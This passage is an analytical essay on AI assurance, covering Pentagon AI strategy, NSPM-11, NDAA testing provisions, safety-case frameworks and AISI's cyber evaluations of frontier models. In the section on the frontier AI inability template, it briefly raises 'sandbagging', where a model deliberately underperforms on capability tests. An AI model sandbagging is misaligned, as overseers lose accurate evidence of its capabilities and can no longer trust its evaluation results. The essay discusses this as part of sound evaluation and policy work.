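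Under the strategy, a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", alongside contracting, hiring and permission to connect software to military networks. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Directive 3000.09 and MIL-STD-882 are department policy, not law, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of either. It could not waive the operational tests that the law requires before a major weapon goes into full production.

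The strategy also requires officials to report how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding will depend mainly on use and effect. The only benchmark the strategy requires for a model's answers is for "objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning. A project manager who finds a dangerous fault and delays deployment for a month will therefore look worse on speed and use, and none of the measures will record the fault that the delay avoided.

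Seven "pace-setting projects" were meant to show what the new approach could do. One covers swarms, and another develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Each had to give a first demonstration within six months, by early July. Removing rules was evidently not enough to keep the projects on schedule. In August, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reported that the department had missed the deadline and made no statement about the projects' status.

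### The presidential memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar requires agencies to use testing and evaluation to make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

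The memorandum's definitions are better than those in most such documents. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". York's SACE method makes a similar distinction. But the memorandum does not specify the level of performance, so an agency can meet the definition of reliability by requiring very little.

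Kane and Chaudhry complained that the memorandum did not say which office would be responsible for assurance or direct any money to it. They are right that it provides no new money, but they are a little unfair about responsibility. The memorandum gives the defence secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to write a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance and to submit standard methods for testing and verification. Kane and Chaudhry also say it requires new models to be deployed within a month, but that requirement comes from the January strategy. The memorandum calls for "rapid onboarding" without specifying a number of days.

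A more serious limitation is that outsiders may never see the testing methods. A small company that builds obstacle detectors, for example, could have its products tested by a method it has not read. Officials will write the methods at "appropriate classification levels," and White House advisers will review them before any publication.

The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth the same month to ask how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, he also asked whether the department had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause such an accident to turn host countries against American bases. That second question is a good defeater, because a weapon could pass every test of accidental failure and still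 be vulnerable to an enemy who causes one deliberately.

### Section 1533 and the deadlines

Congress had already ordered its own assessment framework through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets Pentagon policy each year. The 2026 act became law in December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires a team under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write common standards for AI models. The standards must cover performance, documentation, test procedures, security, ethical principles and how long a validation lasts. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so a model that drafts letters should face a lighter test than one that helps plan strikes.

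| Task | Ordered by | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the section 1533 team | 2026 act | 1 June 2026 |
| First demonstrations of the pace-setting projects | January strategy | 9 July 2026 |
| Update Directive 3000.09 | NSPM-11 | 3 September 2026 |
| Submit standard testing methods | NSPM-11 | 3 October 2026 |
| Name the offices that will lead on each area of AI use | 2026 act | 1 January 2027 |
| Finish the framework | 2026 act | 1 June 2027 |
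| Assess all major AI systems | 2026 act | 1 January 2028 |

Only the first of the section 1533 deadlines had passed by early December 2026. The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each step, but it need not tell the public. There seems to be no public confirmation that it set up the team on time. For the revised directive, an earlier act likewise requires a briefing to Congress within 30 days of any change, but no public notice. A related committee on more advanced AI was due by 1 April, and Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of it by the end of June.

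The framework's timetable fits badly with the January strategy. If the Pentagon meets its target, it will have gone through almost 17 thirty-day cycles of new models between the strategy and the framework's due date. Many of the models the team examines while writing its standards will be out of use before the standards apply. The framework can still be useful if it specifies tests that staff can rerun on each new model. A long report on each model would be much less useful.

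The scope of the duty to assess is a bigger problem for weapons. The duty covers "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users in the department a year and a link to an important information system. Systems still in research or testing are exempt. An office chatbot would easily qualify, but the AI used by a drone squadron with 40 trained operators probably would not, although it might be far more dangerous. Basumallik and colleagues also noticed this and suggested that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess powerful systems that few people use. For now, the safety of such a weapon depends on Directive 3000.09 and the ordinary tests.

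Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, warned that the framework might emphasize safety less in practice than its wording suggests, because the Pentagon's current approach to AI tolerates more risk. Nothing in the section would prevent that. Congress required performance standards but set no minimum. This is sensible when the technology changes so fast, but it leaves the Pentagon to assess its own work.

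### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The White House adds that rivals are fielding autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. If that is right, American caution does not keep such weapons off the battlefield and only leaves American troops to face them with older equipment.

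Faster approval can also improve safety, and the argument for this is better than its critics usually allow. New models tend to be more capable and more robust than old ones, as the Department of War points out, so a slow approval can leave soldiers using the less reliable tool. Adelard similarly noted that when software has a known fault, waiting may be more dangerous than updating. Early use in the field also reveals problems that nobody thought to test for. Some of the rules were also obsolete. Kane and Chaudhry, who want more testing, agree that the Pentagon's removal of non-statutory barriers was long overdue.

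Hegseth compares two risks without estimating either, and which is greater depends on how the model is used. If a model misquotes a travel regulation, a clerk will probably notice and correct it in a few minutes. Fast deployment works well there because people see the mistakes and report them. But the person who approves a strike may have no way to notice that a model has recommended the wrong building, and the feedback arrives after people are dead. The strategy applies the same measures of speed to both uses.

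### The case for more testing

Older military AI did one task and stayed fixed after approval, whereas a general-purpose model does many tasks and its supplier keeps replacing it. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that a single test before deployment is no longer enough. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Developers have released much better models since, so the figures are a poor guide to current performance. The gap between models is more informative than the error rates themselves. It suggests that a model's overall reputation does little to predict how well it will do a particular task, so someone has to test it on that task.

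Kane and Chaudhry's second concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. Fluent recommendations with exact coordinates and a ranking encourage trust whether or not the model is reliable. They add that haste can be self-defeating, since operators who don't know how a model fails will eventually stop using it. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose leading models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry saw no matching increase in the staff or facilities to evaluate those models.

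In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders used Maven, a Palantir system that ran Anthropic's Claude model, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets. That averages one every 86 seconds, so checking each target carefully required either many people or a lot of preparation.

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. AI's role in the strike, if any, has not been established. US officials quoted in press reports blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

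Whatever the investigation finds, software that recommends targets to people appears to fall outside Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapons. If so, its makers would not have needed the senior approvals that a self-aiming gun needs, even though the software can influence many more attacks.

### What Congress proposed for 2027

In May 2026 a House subcommittee drafted a section to close that gap. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the section would extend the Pentagon's policy to AI that recommends or "materially" influences decisions about the use of force. The new policy would have to cover testing, human involvement, auditable records and "rapid revalidation" after changes. Revalidation matters most for monthly updates. The same draft would create a framework for deploying models rapidly, leaving the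 Pentagon to reconcile speed with the need for evidence.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft, finished in June, went into more detail on weapons. It would write the senior review into law, placing the review outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority. An autonomous weapon would need a way for operators to supervise and stop it, a fail-safe return to manual control, and a record of the data and logic used to choose each target. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also ban outright letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft did not directly address the existing power to waive the review in an emergency, so it was unclear whether that power would remain.

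Both drafts included a system for recording AI incidents, and the Senate's version would also collect near misses. This may be the most useful proposal for arguing that a learned component is safe. Engineers need to know how often each kind of failure occurs in real use, and accidents alone are too rare to show it. A hundred reports of a detector briefly failing to detect a person, for example, would warn engineers of the problem long before it caused an accident.

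Negotiators from the two chambers released a joint text, still a bill at that point, on 8 December 2026, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). The testing provisions in the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include a section on deputy directors for the operational test office and the availability of its annual reports, and another that revises the quicker test route Congress created for software a year earlier.

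The bill also covers a national register of test facilities and regional test hubs. In the House draft, the register would list ranges and laboratories owned by universities and companies as well as the government, and officials would choose the hubs partly by how closely the local terrain and weather match real operating conditions. That would help a contractor whose detector has been used only on a dry test track in California. The Senate committee's draft would have the operational test office make sure that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts. This would be a large new job for an office that was facing the loss of two-thirds of its budget.

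## 2021 to 2026: reuse by other governments, vehicle makers and AI laboratories

Safety cases have moved between civil and military engineering for decades. Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had one written in Goal Structuring Notation. Some of the defence-funded work on machine learning has since moved from military to civil use. AI researchers have borrowed its templates, and civil bodies have published guidance on the same problems. Both have often changed what the safety case is meant to prove.

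### Public bodies

*Assurance Cases* (Stroud, 2026), a set of slides from Adelard, lists four pieces of guidance for British government and the nuclear industry. The National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on principles-based assurance in 2021, and the National Protective Security Authority published guidance on "security-informed safety" in 2022. CINIF, a nuclear industry forum, issued its DECLARE guidance in 2024. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, whose industry already depends on safety cases, published guidance on assuring AI and machine learning in April 2026.

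Security-informed safety treats a security weakness as a possible cause of an accident. Adelard had already written PAS 11281, a public specification on this for connected vehicles, and Bloomfield and colleagues drew on it in the Dstl templates. On the invented supply vehicle, anyone who can alter the detector's software can stop it from detecting people, so the safety case has to cover protection of the software against tampering as well as the brakes.

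Defence could also usefully copy a rule from the nuclear industry. Stroud's slides describe the justification for a complex component as having two "legs". In the first, the manufacturer shows that it followed good practice and makes up for any gaps. In the second, people independent of the manufacturer do their own tests and analysis of the product. Nobody may claim the same technique for both legs, so a contractor's track trials could not also count as independent evidence. Under such a rule, QinetiQ would have had to produce some evidence of its own before approving the Nimrod's safety case.

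European Union Regulation 2022/1426 sets performance requirements for automated driving systems in driverless vehicles and gives developers guidance on choosing test scenarios. A company that sells in Europe needs an argument that satisfies both the regulation and its own engineers, and several vehicle companies have adopted safety cases to organize such arguments.

### The Open Autonomy framework

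*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) presents a general safety argument for any developer of driverless vehicles to adapt. Wagner and Carlan both worked at Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company that advises makers of autonomous cars and trucks and assesses defence systems. They started from UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 that sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should consider. They took hazard analysis from MIL-STD-882E, safety management from the Federal Aviation Administration, and engineering methods from two road vehicle standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

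Wagner and Carlan put the hazard analysis from MIL-STD-882E inside a safety case, so its scores become evidence for a claim that a reviewer can dispute. The military standard does not prevent a defence programme from doing the same.

Their top claim is that the "autonomous driver" (the sensors and software that replace a person) is safe enough for its operational design domain. Three branches support it:

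- **"Live It Right"** covers the organisation, including its safety culture and how it decides what risk to accept.
- **"Engineer It Right"** covers the design, from hazard analysis to testing.
- **"Operate It Right"** covers service, and claims that operating limits are in force and that failures occur about as often as the engineers predicted.

The first branch has no close equivalent in the Dstl templates. It is partly meant to stop a company from setting a low standard at launch on the grounds that later updates will fix the faults. Wagner and Carlan draw on a 2017 report by a German government ethics commission when setting risk criteria.

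A developer cannot drive enough miles before launch to show that its vehicles kill fewer people than human drivers do. Wagner and Carlan propose "positive trust balance", which means launching based on good engineering, testing and safety culture, then watching closely for signs that the safety argument was wrong. To detect those signs, they attach a safety performance indicator to each claim in the argument. Lagging indicators count harm and near misses, while leading indicators count the smaller failures that come before harm, such as a sensor losing track of someone.

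An example with invented figures for the supply vehicle shows why leading indicators matter. Suppose its fault tree assumes that the detector misses 2 people in 1,000 and that the safety monitor fails to catch 1 in 20 of those misses. That allows one collision in 10,000 encounters. In the first 4,000 encounters, the engineers should see about 8 misses by the detector. If they see 20, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because if it were correct, 20 or more misses would occur in only about one in 4,000 such periods. Yet the chance that the vehicle had hit nobody would still be better than one in three, and in that case a project that tracked only collisions would have no evidence of the problem.

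An indicator that crosses its limit requires a response, and Wagner and Carlan mention grounding the whole fleet as one option. They admit that weighing safety against availability is hard. This would be harder for an army, whose commander may need the supplies that day.

Uber's self-driving division was the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars, and Edge Case Research reviewed its framework before publication. Aurora, which bought the division in 2021, still uses a version of it. Wagner and Carlan show that the published arguments of Aurora and Waymo fit within their own framework's three branches, but these are broad enough to fit almost any argument. They report no trial in which the framework exposed a fault that engineers had missed. The framework is also only partly open, because they published the first nine levels of the argument but withheld the templates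 for evidence. They left cybersecurity for later work, which is a serious gap for any military user.

Wagner and Carlan suggest using AMLAS for the learned components and do not cite the Dstl templates, so any resemblance to them probably comes from shared sources. Direct reuse is easier to find elsewhere, for example in Dong and colleagues' safety case for an underwater vehicle. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) both cite the templates, though a citation is little evidence of how much of them was used.

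### Safety cases for models with no single use

In August 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), announced a research programme on safety cases for the most advanced general-purpose models. AISI took its definition of a safety case word for word from Defence Standard 00-56, under which a system must be safe "for a given application in a given environment". A supply vehicle has a given application and environment, but a model that writes essays, code and battle plans for millions of people does not in any useful sense. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) accepts this and allows the context to be widespread deployment with open-ended use. This is a large concession, because the vehicle's safety case relied heavily on restricting it to particular routes and weather.

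AISI did not think anyone could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. It proposed writing "sketches" instead, with guesses about the results of future experiments, so that people would have something specific to criticise. It expected these to complement the more general templates that engineers had written for autonomous systems.

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, published that November by researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, was the most detailed early example. It sets out an "inability argument", which holds that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous capability even without safeguards. Here, that capability is helping somebody attack computer systems. The researchers credit the Dstl templates as an influence on their structure, and they use the same notation, side claims and defeaters.

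| Step | Claim | Side claim | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the risk | Neither familiar nor novel kinds of attack pose an unacceptable risk | The two kinds cover every attack | A novel attack may do harm before anyone can respond |
| Pick a scenario | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | These are the easiest scenarios that would cause serious harm | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
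| Pick test tasks | The model stays below set scores on finding and exploiting software flaws | The tasks and scores reflect real attacks | Developers gain by choosing tasks the model does badly |
| Run the tests | The model did stay below those scores | The testers got the best out of the model | Attackers may have better training data than the testers |

The tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. They are easy to mark because the model either finds the string or does not.

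An inability argument reverses the usual incentive to test carefully, because a clumsy test makes the model look safer. Engineers who test a vehicle's detector want it to do well, so they have a reason to fix a test that lowers its score. Under the template, testers should therefore keep improving their prompts, tools and extra training until further effort brings little gain. The template also covers "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms.

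Feakins and colleagues, safety engineering and law researchers at York, found a fault in the first row. The claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence that the developer will monitor for them, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary, with no argument for why those plans would keep the risk acceptable. The criticism is right, and it is strengthened by a defeater the template itself lists, that developers have strong commercial reasons not to switch a model off. There is also no effective way to switch off a model whose weights anyone can download.

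### What happened to the inability argument in 2026

AISI expected that the template's argument would eventually stop working. Its companion article, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, explains that confidence should fall as a model's scores approach the danger threshold, and that developers would then need to argue from safeguards against misuse. The institute's own test results reached that point after about seventeen months.

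AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. No model could complete the institute's expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. A non-expert who can direct such a model has access to far more than an apprentice's skill, so the second claim in the table is no longer credible for this model.

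AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected system. This caveat would matter a great deal to a claim that the model can attack a power station, but it does much less to support a claim that it can't. Under the template, developers should first rule out the easiest harmful scenarios, and many real networks are poorly defended. A developer might still try to argue only that the model can't attack well-defended targets, but would need different tests.

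The April model could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involved industrial control equipment. AISI warned that this was weak evidence of inability because the model had got stuck on the ordinary computing parts, which is an example of an undercutting defeater. The doubt was justified, since AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10.

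Small numbers of attempts are a general problem for this kind of argument. Ten failures in a row are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a model that succeeds about one time in four, and an attacker can try again after a failure.

The tests were also becoming too easy to show how far one leading model was ahead of another. The newer model solved all six of the longest exercises in AISI's narrower set on every attempt, even under a tight limit on computing. In February AISI had estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and the two newest models then exceeded that trend. At the February rate, that length would increase about 34-fold in two years, the longest interval that British rules allow between reviews of an equipment safety case.

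Some people doubted that Mythos was as large a leap as Anthropic suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one of their points, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber tests. This makes the problem worse for inability arguments, because more than one developer can no longer use them.

Developers of weaker models can still use the template. For the strongest models, they now have to argue that their safeguards stop people from misusing an ability the model plainly has. Part of the template still applies, because AISI expects a safeguards argument to include some claims of inability, for example that the model could not cause harm on its own initiative.

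### Bloomfield and Rushby on AI laboratories

Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, think the laboratories are wrong to start with the model instead of the system it is used in. At AISI's conference in November 2024 they presented *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, which applies lessons from systems such as aircraft flight controls. The first of its four questions is "What is the system?" The harm a model can do depends on what people connect it to, who uses it and what else could stop a mistake. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) they say attention has moved from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider backwards.

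Bloomfield and Rushby wrote *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) in support of a later DARPA programme called ANSR. They argue that testing alone cannot provide very high confidence, so where people need it, engineers must also understand how the critical components work inside. Nobody understands a large neural network in that way, which is a reason to guard it with simpler parts, as in the Dstl templates.

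This is convincing for vehicles but harder to apply to a model that anyone can use for anything, because no simple program can recognise every dangerous answer. A company that builds the model into one product can apply it more easily. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such companies would benefit from a "component safety case" from the model's developer, which they could fit into the case for their own product. Developers do not currently supply one. Wagner and Carlan reached a similar conclusion about cars: the autonomous driver's safety case has to fit into the case for the whole vehicle, and each must state what it assumes about the other. A defence contractor that puts a commercial model into a planning system has the same need.

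Barrett and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether the person who signs off understands what they are approving. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, because nobody could have written it otherwise. Language models can now produce a fluent case that no human has thought through. The researchers propose that the decision-maker also write a short "personal understanding statement", arguing that they understand the decision, its framing, the system and the safety argument well enough. Assessors would check whether the person can explain each of these, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. The person would also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

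The idea suits British duty holders, who are seldom specialists. An assessor might ask the supply vehicle's duty holder what would happen if a unit moved the vehicle from mown grass to a wheat field. Someone who had read only the summary might not be able to answer. But the researchers did not give their tests to any real decision-makers, so it is not yet known whether a busy general would take one, or whether people who scored well would make better decisions.

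### Khlaaf and West's objection

Heidy Khlaaf helped write the Dstl templates at Adelard and later joined the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and her colleague Sarah Myers West sharply criticise what AI companies have done with safety cases, calling it "safety revisionism".

Khlaaf and West's argument starts with the risk threshold, the level of danger above which somebody must act. They trace modern thresholds to Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Starr thought engineers should measure risks and leave society to decide which to accept. In Khlaaf and West's account, public institutions settled such limits for nuclear power even during an arms race. No comparable process has set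 limits for AI, and companies have set their own instead.

The second step concerns how AI companies use safety terms. Traditionally, a risk analysis sets the threshold, and the developer then uses a safety case to show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's safety framework referred to a target "based on a safety case", which reverses this order and lets the developer's argument set the standard by which others judge it. Other companies promised to show that their models would not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a probability. For comparison, Khlaaf and West cite safety integrity levels, an industrial scale for the reliability of protective functions. At the lowest level, a function must work at least nine times in ten when needed. At the highest, it must fail less than once in 10,000 times.

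A military duty holder who sees the words "safety case" will reasonably expect the rigour of a defence standard. If the document only shows that a chatbot did well on general tests, the duty holder may approve a system with "a veneer of safety". Khlaaf and West argue that Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that examined language models for military use, evaluated broad capabilities when it should have tested particular military uses. They criticise AISI for the same reason. They also warn that low military standards can spread to civil infrastructure, because each sector borrows the other's rules.

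The point about context is very strong, because a model's score on general puzzles is almost no guide to whether it will identify the right building in a bad photograph. The claim that companies are weakening defence standards is less well supported, since Defence Standard 00-056 and MIL-STD-882 still contain their old requirements. The clearest loosening since the paper appeared is the Pentagon's board for waiving rules, which officials created using the same arms-race reasoning that Khlaaf and West criticise. Companies may have encouraged that reasoning, but a minister or secretary who wants speed can adopt it without company influence.

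Khlaaf and West are also too dismissive of risks from what models can do, which they call speculative. AISI's 2026 results are measurements, and a model that can take over a poorly defended network is a hazard in any ordinary sense. Khlaaf and West also exclude human performance as a yardstick because machines and people fail in different ways. This is not quite right, since that difference is a good reason to compare the two hazard by hazard. The supply drone's detector would have failed such a comparison because it missed more wires than the pilot did.

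### The replies

The cyber template, written before the attack, expresses its threshold in words because nobody can yet measure these risks reliably enough to test a number, and a false number would suggest rigour that doesn't exist. AISI left the choice of threshold to governments, as Starr would have wished. They had agreed in Seoul in 2024 to develop thresholds together. This position is honest, but it means a developer has to argue that a risk is acceptable before anyone has decided which risks are.

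Feakins and colleagues give the best reply, although they do not address Khlaaf and West directly. They agree with much of Khlaaf and West's diagnosis. AI companies borrow the prestige of safety cases but omit most of the method, especially the work done before release. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and crash-free testing is only part of the evidence. The typical AI safety case relies mainly on tests. One influential paper recommended "risk cases" alongside safety cases, apparently overlooking that the MOD had considered and rejected Haddon-Cave's term.

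To restore what is missing, they sketch a safety case in which each hazard has evidence from development, deployment and service, with a hazard log and a named person who accepts the remaining risk. They would also welcome industry standards for AI similar to the safety integrity levels. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which builds on the Pentagon's ethical principles, likewise ties its top claim to a "defined scope" and to the system's whole life.

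The repair is incomplete for the most severe harms. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem to be infinite, and they suggest that the ALARP test eases this problem. It probably makes the problem worse, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss. Engineers would first need a limit on tolerable risk, and Khlaaf and West say no public body has set one. A British duty holder can refuse to sign for a supply vehicle, but the decision about a general-purpose model usually rests with the company that built it.
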